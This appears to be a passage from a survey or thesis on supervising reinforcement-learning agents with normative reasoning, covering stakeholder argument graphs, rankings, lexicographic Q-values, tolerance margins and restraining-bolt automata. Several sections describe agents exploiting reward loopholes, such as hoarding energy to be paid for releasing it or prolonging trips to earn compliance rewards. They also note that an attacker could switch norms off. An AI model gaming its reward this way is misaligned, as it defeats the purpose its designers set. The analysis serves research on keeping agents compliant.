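Alcaraz keeps Jiminy's stakeholder models but uses a simpler procedure. Each model lists the arguments its stakeholder considers relevant to a norm, and the judge evaluates the pooled arguments regardless of who supplied them. In the taxi example, the company contributes the exemption for taxis and the argument that cancels it when the taxi is off duty. The police contribute the arguments about parking and high-speed roads.

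The judge uses a ranking of the stakeholders only if the norm remains undecided, meaning that it is neither in the extension nor attacked by an argument in the extension. When two arguments attack each other, and a party that considers one relevant outranks every party that considers the other relevant, the judge removes the attack on the higher-ranked party's argument. If the norm is still undecided, the judge treats it as defeated and returns 0.

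Suppose a taxi on duty stops on the road beside a half-empty lot. The police rank above the company, which ranks above the customer, unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Arguments besides the ban and the taxi exemption | Ranking used? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Police: "parking near" attacks the exemption | no | −1 |
| The same, and customer: "in a hurry" attacks the ban | no | 0 |
| Police: "parking near" and company: "heavy luggage" attack each other | yes | −1 |
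| The same, but the company ranks above the police | yes | 0 |
| The same, with the police on top but listing both arguments as relevant | yes, without effect | 0 |

In the second case, the lowest-ranked party defeats the norm with an exception that nobody answers. The police could easily have answered it by arguing that being in a hurry is no excuse, but whoever wrote their model didn't think of it. Their higher rank doesn't help, because the judge doesn't consult the ranking when the norm is clearly defeated.

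This is reasonable if the exception is a good one, since even a low-ranked party can be right. But the ranking doesn't protect a norm from a bad exception. Alcaraz's models draw on a shared, finite list of arguments, so designers could ask the higher-ranked parties to reply to every argument that attacks a norm. They would need to do this before training, and again whenever someone adds an argument.

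A norm can stay undecided even with a complete ranking, as in the last case. The police consider both arguments relevant and can't outrank themselves, so the judge removes neither attack. The ranking also fails if three arguments form a circle in which each attacks the next, because no two of them attack each other.

Counting an undecided norm as not violated gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. This makes less sense for a supervisor than for a criminal court, where a mistake could send someone to prison. A supervisor's false alarm may only cost the taxi a fare, while a missed violation could teach it to endanger people. The taxi company also doesn't have to win the argument about luggage, because a tie is enough for the norm to count as not violated.

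Letting the designer choose the default for each norm would be safer. For example, an undecided parking norm could count as not violated, while an undecided norm against endangering pedestrians could count as violated. Whatever the default, the log should mark undecided norms separately, since each one points to a dispute the designers haven't resolved.

Alcaraz's experiments don't test any of this. The taxi grid has only two stakeholders, and none of its argument graphs contain mutual attacks, so the judge never needed the ranking.

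### Votes, rankings and learned preferences

A designer could also let each model reach its own verdict and take a majority vote. Alcaraz objects that a party then can't share a very relevant argument that might have changed the others' minds. If the company and the customer know only about the exemption for taxis, they outvote the police two to one, and the nearby parking lot doesn't affect the verdict. The outcome also depends on who gets a vote. Adding a drivers' association that always agrees with the company would double the company's influence.

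Liao and colleagues also reject majority rule, and they don't want the law, the manufacturer or the user to prevail in every case. They point out that a device that reported every offence its owner committed would find few buyers. People's views also depend on their role. As pedestrians, people prefer cars that would sacrifice one passenger to save several people in the street, but they don't want to buy one.

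A ranking that changes with the context avoids some of these problems. Jiminy's last remedy works this way, and *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) applies a similar idea to planning. Its method computes a policy for each context, using that context's priority order, and combines the policies into one. The combined policy must have no cycles. Otherwise, a robot could leave a room because of the priorities that apply inside it, then return because of those that apply in the corridor.

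A system can learn priorities from its users instead of having them fixed in advance. In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (2023), Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin do this for agents that manage energy in a simulated smart grid. Symbolic judges from the AJAR framework score each agent on several moral values, such as ecology and well-being. Chaput and colleagues keep these scores separate, whereas the original framework merges them into one number.

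Merging scores on different values into one number can hide a conflict between those values. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Chaput's doctoral thesis, illustrates this with three actions. The first scores 0.5 on each of two values, the second scores 1 and 0, and the third scores 0 and 1. All three average 0.5, so an agent given only the average has no basis for choosing among them, though a user would probably care a great deal which one it picked.

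The agents first try out many actions and learn a separate Q-value for each moral value. To find good compromises as well as extreme options, some agents explore with almost all the weight on one value, and others weigh all values equally. Once a system is in use, it compares each action's Q-value with the Q-value the action would have if it always earned the highest possible reward:

satisfaction = Q(s, a) / Q_ideal(s, a)

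The result is a number between 0 and 1 for each moral value. Users set the minimum they would accept and can name alternatives, such as "at least 60% for both ecology and well-being, or 80% for ecology and 50% for well-being". If an action meets one of these standards, the agent goes ahead without asking. Otherwise, the situation is a dilemma for this user. If the scores in the example above were satisfaction levels, none of the three actions would be acceptable.

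The system then shows the user the possible actions, leaving out near-duplicates and any action that is worse than another on at least one value and better on none. The user picks an action and describes the context in which it should apply by setting a range for each observation, such as temperature or time of day. When a later dilemma falls within these ranges, the agent repeats the action without asking. Chaput and colleagues report that their agents quickly learned to settle dilemmas this way, which reduced the burden on users.

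This lets users say what they want in a concrete situation, which is easier than choosing numerical weights or foreseeing every context. But the agent stores only the choice, not the reason for it. If a user turns down the heating because the house is empty, and the observations don't record who is home, the agent will do the same when a guest is there. A user who sets very low standards will also never hear about a dilemma, because some action will always be acceptable.

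The method settles conflicts between one user's values, while Jiminy deals with conflicts between parties. How much each approach loses depends on the dispute:

| Dispute | Majority vote | Fixed ranking | Learned user preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this lot count as parking nearby? | The party with the best argument can lose | The top party's answer stands even if it is wrong | A passenger gets to interpret a traffic rule |
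| Should the speaker report a threat or protect privacy? | The result depends on who gets a vote | The same party wins with or without a threat | The user decides for the people in danger |
| Should a home save energy or stay warm? | There may be only one person to vote | The same order applies in summer and winter | The user has to answer questions |

Learned preferences fit the last dispute best, because the user bears most of the consequences. They fit the speaker poorly, because its owner may be the person planning the attack. Disputes about classification call for an exchange of arguments, since one answer is often better than another. When duties clash and no argument settles the matter, some party has to prevail. A context-dependent ranking at least lets the answer vary by situation.

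### Who sets the ranking?

Jiminy and π-NoCCHIO both take the ranking as given, so whoever writes it has a lot of power. In the speaker example, a single rule determined whether the household's privacy or the law prevailed. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* acknowledges that such priorities often rest on experts' subjective input and have significant ethical implications.

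The 2018 version of *The Jiminy Advisor* suggests that certification authorities could set the order of values when they approve a product for sale, and that users could choose the order themselves in systems that can't do much harm. This division is sensible, and a public authority can at least be asked to justify its decision. But it doesn't make the ranking neutral, because the law is one of the stakeholders, and a state agency that ranked the law first would be deciding in the state's favour.

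Liao and colleagues compare their problem to international law, where no country ranks above another. If an inheritance dispute involves two countries, each has its own rules about whose law applies. Jiminy has only one set of these rules, which makes it more predictable but gives the parties no say in the rules unless someone consults the parties beforehand.

The order in which parties submit their norms also matters. According to the 2018 version, a user who submits norms after seeing those of the manufacturer and the legal system may have an unfair advantage. The last party to add an exception in π-NoCCHIO may have the same advantage, because it knows that nobody will answer. Designers could reduce this advantage by collecting all the models at once and giving each party the same number of rounds to reply.

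### Does the model represent the person?

A stakeholder model can only contain what someone thought of in advance. Liao and colleagues accept this limit and note that lawmakers don't foresee every danger either. But courts interpret laws and lawmakers amend them, while a stored model applies the same norms until someone updates it. In the 2018 version, Liao and colleagues expect manufacturers and users to write a document stating their norms, but leave its form open.

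People also change their minds. *The Jiminy Advisor* originally assumed that a stakeholder's values would stay the same throughout the system's lifetime, which is implausible for a family with growing children. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) treats changing preferences as a reason to prepare several policies in advance, so that an agent can switch between them without downtime.

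In their summary of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues say they resolve dilemmas while the device is running because stakeholders may change. If the designers settled every dilemma before release, they would have to start again whenever a stakeholder joined, left or changed. With Jiminy, they can replace one norm base and leave the rest alone. This argument is weaker for π-NoCCHIO, because its agent has already learned from the old models and would have to be retrained.

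It is also unclear whom a model represents. The smart speaker has one model for the whole household, although a teenager and a parent may want different things from a device that listens to both. A guest whose voice it records has no model. Adding models would represent more people but create more conflicts for the supervisor to resolve.

### Secrets and strategic silence

Liao and colleagues want the stakeholders' norms to be public so that others can criticise them. Alcaraz worries that a manufacturer's model might reveal how a product works or what the company has agreed with its business partners. In an ordinary debate, people choose which arguments to disclose and when, but a stakeholder model contains everything from the start. Other parties can use it against its owner, so the safest strategy may be to put very little in it.

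Combining norms and arguments from different stakeholders can be useful. The law's GDPR argument against collecting data depends on the manufacturer's norm that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. Without that norm, Jiminy would not have recommended complying with the GDPR. In the taxi example, the company itself supplied the argument that cancels the exemption for off-duty taxis. Without that argument, the company's off-duty taxis could stop on the road wherever no parking was nearby.

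Other parties can fill some of these gaps, but only if they know what is missing. The law's model could include the norm about Norwegian companies, and the police could add the argument about off-duty taxis. But if a manufacturer knows that its speakers often mistake films for real threats and doesn't say so, nobody else may be able to supply that argument.

Alcaraz addresses the privacy problem by removing the stakeholder models after training. The agent then chooses actions using its learned Q-values, so the deployed system doesn't have to contain anyone's private arguments. If it later causes harm, investigators can reconnect the models and use them to judge the recorded situation. Alcaraz compares this to a house search and suggests that investigators should need a warrant.

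This is an advantage over Jiminy, which needs the models whenever it makes a recommendation. This protects secrets from people who buy or steal the device, but not from whoever trains the agent. It also doesn't remove the incentive to stay silent, because a company that expects investigators may one day read the models might leave out the arguments that would incriminate it.

An investigator can use the reconnected models to determine which norms applied and whether the agent violated them, but not to fully explain why the agent acted as it did. The models are useful only if they are the same ones used to train the agent. A company that stored its own model could quietly add an exception after an accident, so an independent body should keep the original versions, along with the ranking and the program that extracts the facts.

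## Training an agent on the supervisor's verdicts

Suppose a self-driving car plans the shortest route without considering the norms, and the route includes a private road that it must not enter. A filter blocks the car only when it reaches the entrance. In an example by Neufeld, the car then has to turn round and find another way. If the street leading to the private road is one-way, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. The filter allowed every earlier step because each was legal, but together they made a violation unavoidable.

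The supervisor can find the action that violates the fewest norms now, but the agent's Q-values predict only reward, so nothing in the system estimates which choice will lead to more violations later. Alcaraz raises this objection to both the Vienna supervisor and Jiminy, which approve actions before the agent takes them and never learn from the results.

A filter doesn't need retraining when the norms change, and it can show the derivation behind each intervention, whereas a trained agent's Q-values don't contain the norms.

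One option is to keep the filter and train it. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, watches the agent. If the agent stays idle while someone is drowning, the judge reports the obligation the agent should have fulfilled (to rescue the person) and the reason for it (someone is drowning). The part of the system that builds the filter then learns from this pair. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses the same kind of feedback to teach an agent which reasons take priority. Its method guarantees that the agent's reasoning will match the feedback in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts. One weakness, acknowledged in the 2024 paper, is that people who judge case by case may contradict themselves.

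The other possibility is to send the verdicts to the learning agent as numbers.

### One judge for each moral value

In the *AJAR* framework, each judge uses an argument graph to score the agent on one moral value. In the graph for environmental sustainability, for example, "low gas emissions" counts in favour of the agent's last action and "high gas emissions" counts against it. Other arguments are neutral and only attack arguments that don't fit the situation. The score depends on the arguments that survive:

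score = pros / (pros + cons)

If no arguments for or against survive, the score is ½. In Alcaraz's account of the framework, an aggregation function then combines all the judges' scores with the task reward. The agent learns from the result as it would from any other reward.

Designers can use the graphs to close loopholes. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, another chapter of Chaput's doctoral thesis, describes an agent that hoards energy at one step to be rewarded for giving it away at the next. The designer can add the argument "stored a lot of energy at the previous step", which attacks the argument "gave energy away". The agent then no longer gets a high score for this trick.

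In the same chapter, Chaput points out a flaw in the scoring formula. An action with three arguments in its favour and none against scores 1, and so does an action with four, so the agent gets no signal that it has improved. Chaput tried four other formulas. One starts at 0.5, then adds a fixed amount for each surviving argument in favour and subtracts the same amount for each one against. If the graph has five possible arguments on each side, three in favour and none against give 0.8, and four give 0.9. But some arguments may be impossible to satisfy together, in which case even the best behaviour can't score 1.

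Combining the judges' scores is just as difficult. An average lets the agent make up for poor sustainability with low costs. Taking the lowest score forces it to work on whichever value it serves worst. But if one graph is badly written and never gives more than 0.2, the agent gets no useful feedback on the other values. As a compromise, Chaput picks one judge's score at random, with a probability proportional to its distance from 1. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the agent receives the lowest one 75% of the time.

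Chaput tested the judges in simulated neighbourhoods with 26 or 101 buildings. The four values were security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness (whether comfort is spread fairly) and environmental sustainability. There was no separate task reward because the values already covered supplying buildings at a reasonable price. In some runs, only the affordability judge was active at first, and the other three became active after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps.

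The chapter concludes that agents can learn from such judges. In a parallel version that used logical rules instead of argument graphs, agents scored close to 1 when the only value was affordability or security of supply, but about 0.5 when it was inclusiveness. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) report that agents in the smart grid also adapted when the judges' rules changed. An agent that keeps learning while in use therefore doesn't always have to start again when the norms change, though it may violate a new norm until it has learned to follow it.

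All these scores are averages of the rewards the judges gave, so they measure how much reward the agents earned, not whether the judges reward good behaviour. The chapter presents the experiments as a proof of concept and doesn't compare the agents with other learning methods. The research continues in a project funded for 2026–2027 that uses argumentation to build and explain reward functions (Chaput, 2026, *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés*).

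### When is a penalty large enough?

A combined reward like AJAR's lets the agent offset a violation with other rewards. Alcaraz accepts this trade-off for ethics but not for norms. In the taxi example, stopping illegally is worth 40 points more than driving to the parking lot at 50 km/h, so any penalty above 40 prevents it. If the fare rises so that stopping is worth 1,000 points, the penalty has to exceed 940. Alcaraz argues that when rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty is sure to prevent violations.

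This argument doesn't apply when rewards are bounded. Suppose an agent earns between 0 and 10 points per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Its expected discounted return is at most 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 points. If the agent can always comply, whatever state it is in, a penalty above 100 makes every violation worse for the agent than complying.

If a profitable step now makes a violation unavoidable 20 steps later, discounting shrinks the penalty to about 12%, so the full penalty has to be more than 800. Neufeld adopts a general result from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues: if a policy exists that meets the norms, some finite weight on violations is large enough to make the agent follow the norms first and pursue reward second. A later section covers how to compute such a weight.

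The objection is therefore strongest for agents such as automated traders, whose profits have no obvious ceiling. For other agents, the practical difficulty is that the designer has to know the largest possible reward and adjust the penalty whenever the task changes.

Alcaraz notes that multiplying the reward by zero whenever the agent violates a norm would turn a loss of 10 points into 0, so the agent would benefit from violating norms whenever it expects a loss. The penalty for two violations would also be no larger than for one.

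### Ranking norms above reward

Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning avoids setting an exchange rate between violations and reward. The agent keeps two sets of Q-values. It updates Q_R with the task reward and Q_V with the supervisor's verdicts, which are −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. To choose an action, it uses lexicographic selection:

1. Keep only the actions with the highest Q_V, which are those with the fewest expected violations.
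2. Among these, take the action with the highest Q_R.

In the taxi example, the first step removes stopping and driving at 70 km/h, and the second picks 50 km/h over 30. The result would be the same even if stopping were worth a million points.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't matter with this method. If a violation counts as −1,000 instead of −1, every Q_V is multiplied by 1,000, and the actions stay in the same order.

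A thresholded version treats all actions whose Q_V reaches a set value as equally acceptable. With a threshold of −0.5, the agent may choose any action with at most 0.5 expected violations. If no action reaches the threshold, the agent takes the one with the highest Q_V. Neufeld sets the threshold to 0, which is the same as strict ranking because Q_V is never positive. With any other threshold, the size of the penalty matters again.

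Neufeld first tested the method in a tiny Pac-Man game with 15 cells, one ghost and one power pellet. The norm base required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and constitutive norms specified that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000:

| Agent learned from | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
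|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Reward and verdicts | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Reward and verdicts | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

An agent that added a weighted penalty to its reward got exactly the same results as the agent that used ranking. This supports the point about bounded rewards, since a game of Pac-Man has a maximum score.

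The filter stopped the reward-only Pac-Man agent from eating ghosts but made it play much worse. Training on the supervisor's verdicts avoided this drop in performance, but without the filter the agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Nearly all of these were avoidable, since the same agent ate only one ghost with the filter on. The combination did best because training taught the agent to plan around the norm and the filter caught its remaining mistakes.

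Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost and retrained the agent, without having to find and remove a penalty by hand. The agent's results were then identical to those of the reward-only agent.

The larger maze from the earlier tests has too many situations to store a Q-value for each, so Neufeld's agent estimated Q-values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step. Under strict ranking, Pac-Man then never moved from its starting position, because staying there carried no risk of a violation and no reward could outweigh the risk of leaving.

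The agent with a weighted penalty did play. Over 1,000 games, it ate 34 ghosts without a filter and 21 with one, while a filtered agent that had learned from reward only ate 43. Neufeld concludes that training is more effective than filtering here, probably because the agent learns not to get trapped between two scared ghosts. The difference between 34 and 43 could easily be due to chance, but the advantage of combining both methods is harder to explain that way.

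A trained agent can also follow only the distinctions that its features represent. Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, and it kept avoiding both because its features didn't record colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts in 1,000 games, but also 20 orange ones. The reward-only agent with a filter ate no orange ghosts and needed no new features.

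### Counting violations

In this first version, an action gets a verdict of −1 whether it violates one norm or several. This is a problem when every available action violates a norm. The pacifist merchant ought to avoid dangerous areas but negotiate with the bandits if attacked there, and it has to cross one dangerous area to reach the market. Once it is there, fighting and handing over its goods both score −1, so the merchant fights to keep the goods.

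Neufeld solved this in 2024 with violation counting. For each action, the theorem prover lists every obligation it can derive and checks whether the facts show that the agent fulfils it. The number it doesn't fulfil is the violation count. The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_V.
2. Among these, keep the actions that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest Q_R.

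Fighting violates two norms and handing over the goods violates one, so the merchant now hands them over.

Neufeld also tested a map with four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant can either enter a second area and meet no more, or go around it and later have to pass through two others. The trained merchant enters the second area, committing one violation instead of two. A filter would have blocked this choice because a legal alternative was available at the time.

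The order of the steps makes this possible. If the agent looked at the current violation count first, it would behave like the filter. But with this order, leaving discounting aside, the agent would rather violate five norms in one step than one norm in each of two steps, because Q_V still counts the steps with a violation, however many norms are violated in each. Alcaraz's agent adds up the verdicts for all norms, so it would choose the two single violations.

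Discounting can also distort the choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps away have a combined weight of about 0.7, less than one violation now, so the agent would commit two violations later to avoid one now. For tasks that always end, Alcaraz recommends a discount factor of 1 for Q_V, so that later violations count in full, but the taxi experiments used 0.99.

Running a theorem prover at every step slows down training. Neufeld therefore computes the violation counts beforehand, for every action under every combination of the labels that the norms refer to, and stores them in a table. The merchant's table took 484 milliseconds to build and cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4.5 seconds to 21 milliseconds. A filter can use the same table during operation. However, each additional label doubles the number of combinations, so 20 labels give more than a million.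 Changing the norms also requires a new table.

### How much tolerance?

Strict ranking makes the agent give up any amount of reward to avoid the smallest expected violation. It also makes the agent sensitive to estimation errors. If two actions are equally good but their Q_V values are −0.001 and −0.002 because learning is unfinished, the agent discards the second one. Alcaraz therefore proposes a tolerance margin δ. The agent keeps every action whose Q_V is at most δ below the best value, then chooses among them by reward.

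The thesis gives an example with three actions:

| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Strict ranking selects action a. With δ = 0.3, the agent accepts any action with a Q_V of at least 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Actions a and c pass, and the agent selects c because it earns more. Unlike a fixed threshold, this cutoff depends on the best available action. If the best Q_V were −2, the cutoff would be −2.3.

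Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the distance between the best and worst values. For 10%, the cut-off is:

0 − 0.10 × |0 − (−1)| = −0.1

The thesis gives this as 0.1, but it should be -0.1 because Q_V can never be above 0. Only action a passes, so the agent behaves as it would under strict ranking.

A drawback of a percentage cut-off is that a terrible option can make a bad one acceptable. If a fourth action is added with a Q_V of −10 and a low reward, the cut-off drops to −1, b passes, and the agent selects b. The agent would never take the new action, but adding it makes the agent accept one expected violation.

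A margin also doesn't limit the total number of violations, because the agent applies it again at every step. In Q-learning, the Q_V of an action estimates future violations by assuming that the agent will minimise them from the next step on. Since the agent uses its margin at those steps too, over n steps it can accumulate up to n × δ more expected violations than necessary. Suppose a taxi makes 60 moves and can save time on each one by adding 0.2 expected violations. With δ = 0.3, the margin allows all of these choices, which together add 12 expected violations.

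A fixed threshold has the same problem. To enforce a limit for the whole trip, the agent would have to track how much of its allowance it has used, for example by including the remainder in its state.

### The taxi in the grid world

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO in four versions of a ten-by-ten grid of road, pavement and wall cells. The taxi moves up, down, left or right, slowly or fast. It loses 1 point for a slow move, 0.5 for a fast one and 10 for bumping into a wall, and earns 100 for taking a passenger to a building. One passenger waits on the road. The other counts as being at a parking spot, but the taxi loses 5 points for the extra time that passenger takes. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with exceptions like those in the running example. An episode lasts at most 60 moves.

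Alcaraz compared only two agents, which used the same judge and rewards and differed only in whether they applied strict ranking or a tolerance margin. The tests therefore can't show whether the architecture does better than a filter or Neufeld's agent. A sufficiently large fixed penalty would probably have worked too, because the rewards in the grid are bounded.

In versions A and B, the agents trained for 2,000,000 steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop. Alcaraz then observed a separate run without random exploration. In version A, the taxi earned 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. The taxi is off duty in the morning and sees the time only in blocks of five steps, so it couldn't tell that its shift was about to begin. It lost the other two points by stepping back instead of picking up its passenger.

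Version B removes the time cost while the taxi is empty and adds 50 points for picking up a passenger, or 45 if the pick-up is at the parking spot. Early in training, the average reward fell along with the number of violations, because the taxi first found the bonus for the passenger on the road, then learned that this pick-up violated a norm, and only later found the other passenger. It eventually earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation, partly by waiting for the evening, when an exception allowed it to drive fast.

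Version C tests whether a human operator can overrule the judge. For each norm, the operator can add one of three labels to what the agent observes. "On" means the norm applies and no exception counts, "off" means an exception holds, and "none" leaves the decision to the judge. During training, the program sets these labels at random, and "on" or "off" replaces the judge's decision on whether the norm applies. The agent learns how to behave under each label, so the operator can use the labels after training.

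This restores some of the flexibility of a filter, but only for norms the agent has trained with. The operator can't add a new norm or rewrite an old one. The labels also multiply the situations the agent has to learn. With three norms, every state has 27 versions. Alcaraz warns that an attacker could switch norms off, and suggests leaving the most sensitive norms out of the operator's control.

In the test, the program switched the speed limit on with a probability of 10%, even when an exception would have applied. Alcaraz concluded from the recorded moves that the taxi learned to respect these interventions, but the thesis gives no figures. The test also didn't cover switching a norm off, which is the riskier use.

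In version D, crossing a single pavement cell avoids a long detour. The strict agent kept off the pavement. The other agent, which had a margin of 1, took the shortcut and earned more, with one violation. This margin allows one violation at each decision, although Alcaraz describes it as tolerating one violation. On a map with two such shortcuts, the taxi could take both. It could also speed on every move, since each fast move saves half a point and adds only one violation. The thesis reports only one violation and doesn't explain why the taxi kept to the speed limit.

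## Norms with deadlines and larger environments

Suppose the taxi must deliver each passenger by a promised time. Ten minutes before the deadline, with the passenger still on board, the supervisor can't tell whether the taxi will violate this norm. After the deadline, an empty taxi looks the same whether it delivered its passenger on time, delivered them late or never had one. The supervisor can't judge compliance from a single state, because the norm covers a stretch of time.

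Obligations differ in how they relate to time:

- An immediate obligation (also called "punctual") applies at the moment its condition holds, such as the duty to stop at a red light.
- An achievement obligation requires something at least once before a deadline, such as delivering the passenger.
- A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep something up until an event releases it, such as leaving the hazard lights on from a breakdown until the tow truck arrives.

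A designer can sometimes add the relevant history to the state by hand, as the Vienna group did with the fact violated_blue. Temporal logic and automata provide a general method.

### Formulas about a whole run

The original linear temporal logic describes runs that never end. De Giacomo and Vardi examine a version for finite runs in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, which suits an agent whose task has an end. Its formulas combine labels using "and", "or" and "not", plus a few operators about time:

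- "Next p" means that there is a next step and p is true in it.
- p U q, read "p until q", means that q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- ◇p, "eventually p", means that p is true now or at some later step.
- G(p), "always p", means that p is true from now to the end of the run.

Some formulas change their meaning on finite runs. "Always eventually at the depot" normally means that the taxi keeps returning there forever. On a finite run it only means that the taxi is at the depot at the last step.

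A program can turn any such formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. At each step, the current labels and the automaton's previous state determine its next state. It is in a "final" state exactly when the run so far satisfies the formula. Its state records only what it needs from the run to evaluate the formula, which for the delivery norm is whether a delivery is still due.

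### Why one formula is not enough

Training the agent to satisfy a single formula that joins all the norms failed for the merchant who should avoid danger but negotiate once in danger. Neufeld and colleagues prove that contrary-to-duty obligations cause the same problem in general.

If the formula accepts only runs that comply with every norm, deleting the contrary-to-duty obligation doesn't change its meaning, because a run that fulfils the primary duty never activates that obligation. The engineer could instead accept any run in which the agent makes up for each violation by fulfilling the duty that follows from it. Deleting the primary duty then changes nothing, because a run that violates it and makes up for the violation is accepted just like one that complies. In Forrester's puzzle about gentle killing, a gentle killing is therefore as bad as a brutal one under the first formula and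 as good as no killing under the second.

Conflicts between norms cause a similar problem. If the agent can't avoid a situation in which two norms clash, no run satisfies the combined formula, so a run with one unavoidable violation fails just as a run with ten does. The engineer can write priorities into the conditions of the norms, but has to foresee each clash to do so.

Neufeld and colleagues also show that no temporal formula can behave like an obligation. Suppose a formula X meant "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. Then not-X would mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run would satisfy not-X. A compliant run would then satisfy both X and not-X, which is impossible.

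A formula only divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't, which is the underlying difficulty Prakken and Sergot found in standard deontic logic. Writing a separate formula for each norm makes it possible to count violations. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by the Vienna group, gives an example from driving. Cars must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the car behind comes closer, the driver should slow down to leave more space ahead. With separate formulas, a tailgated driver violates the first norm but can still comply with the second.

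### One automaton for each norm

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to train agents with such formulas. The method is named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. An authority writes formulas about the features of the world it observes, which may differ from those the agent uses. The agent earns extra reward when its run satisfies a formula.

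Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, reversed this. In their normative restraining bolt, each formula describes a violation, and the agent pays a penalty when its automaton reaches a final state. With β as the condition, α as what the norm requires and δ as the deadline or release, the formulas are:

| Obligation | Violation formula | Meaning |
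|---|---|---|
| Immediate | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | At some point β holds and α doesn't |
| Achievement | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After β, the deadline arrives before α has happened |
| Maintenance | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | After β, α stops before the release comes |

For the delivery norm, β is picking up a passenger, α is delivering them and δ is the deadline. With a penalty of 50, a short run could look like this:

| Step | Event | Automaton afterwards | Penalty |
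|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taxi drives around empty | no duty open | 0 |
| 2 | Picks up a passenger | duty open | 0 |
| 3 | Sits in traffic | duty open | 0 |
| 4 | Deadline arrives | violated, then reset to no duty open | 50 |
| 5 | Delivers the passenger late | no duty open | 0 |
| 6 | Picks up another passenger | duty open | 0 |
| 7 | Delivers before the deadline | no duty open | 0 |

Under the exact definition of "until", a delivery in the same step as the deadline is also too late.

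Without the reset in step 4, the automaton would stay in its final state and the taxi would incur a penalty at every step, whatever it did. The merchant would likewise have no reason to avoid a second dangerous area after entering the first. But the reset also ends the duty, so the taxi in step 5 has no normative reason to deliver its late passenger. Whoever writes the norms must add a contrary-to-duty obligation if the taxi should still make the delivery.

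For maintenance obligations, the automaton instead returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so the obligation stays in force and each further step of non-compliance incurs another penalty. A car that leaves its hazard lights off for three steps therefore commits three violations. If the simulator's steps were half as long, the same behaviour would count as six violations.

Each exception has its own formula, with a reward that cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for extracting wood but got them back if it was carrying none at the time. It extracted wood exactly once. An engineer can also see from the two automata when the agent relied on the exception, which is the advantage of Alcaraz's notion of defeat. The reward must not exceed the penalty, or the agent will earn points by using the exception.

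The agent has to observe the automata's states as well as the world. Otherwise its next penalty would depend on something it can't see, and its situation would no longer be a Markov decision process. Each added norm multiplies the number of combined states. The automata also take the agent's actions as input, so they don't need the workaround in the 2022 formulas, which expressed "extracting wood" as being at a tree in one step and at cut wood in the next. Those formulas would also have stopped the merchant from walking from a tree to a cell where wood was already lying.

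Looking up an automaton's next state is much faster than running a theorem prover. However, the automata contain no constitutive norms, so someone has to make sure the labels already reflect what counts as what.

### Why rewarding compliance backfires

Most norms are conditional, and a conditional formula is true whenever its condition is false. In AIhub's example, cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. An agent rewarded whenever this formula is true also earns the reward on an empty street, so it has a reason to prolong the trip.

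Neufeld and colleagues show this on a small map where the merchant must not extract wood. Extracting a resource earns 50 points, and selling one at the market earns 100. The merchant can take only ore, take both ore and wood, or stay with the bandits and keep failing to escape until the damage ends its run. The first two options take 10 steps and the third takes 15, with a loss of 50 points at the end. If r is the reward for each compliant step, or the penalty for a violation, a discount factor of 0.9 gives these totals:

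| Option | Rewarding compliance | Penalising violation |
|---|---|---|
| Take only ore | 75.4 + 6.51r | 75.4 |
| Take ore and wood | 143.0 + 5.86r | 143.0 − 0.66r |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.3 + 7.94r | −10.3 |

With rewards, r has to be above 103.1 to make the first option better than the second, but below 60.0 to make it better than the third, so no value of r works. With penalties, staying with the bandits earns nothing extra, so any r above 103.1 works.

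The example depends on its settings, and with a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 100 per compliant step would work. The calculation also assumes that the merchant loses only one step's reward when it breaks the ban. If "always" is read literally, a broken formula stays broken and the merchant would lose the reward for every remaining step. Any r between about 22 and 60 would then work, but the merchant would lose nothing more for further violations. Penalties avoid both problems.

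They don't guarantee that an agent does its task, though. If the task involves a violation whose penalty exceeds the task's reward, doing nothing is still the best option.

### Computing the penalties

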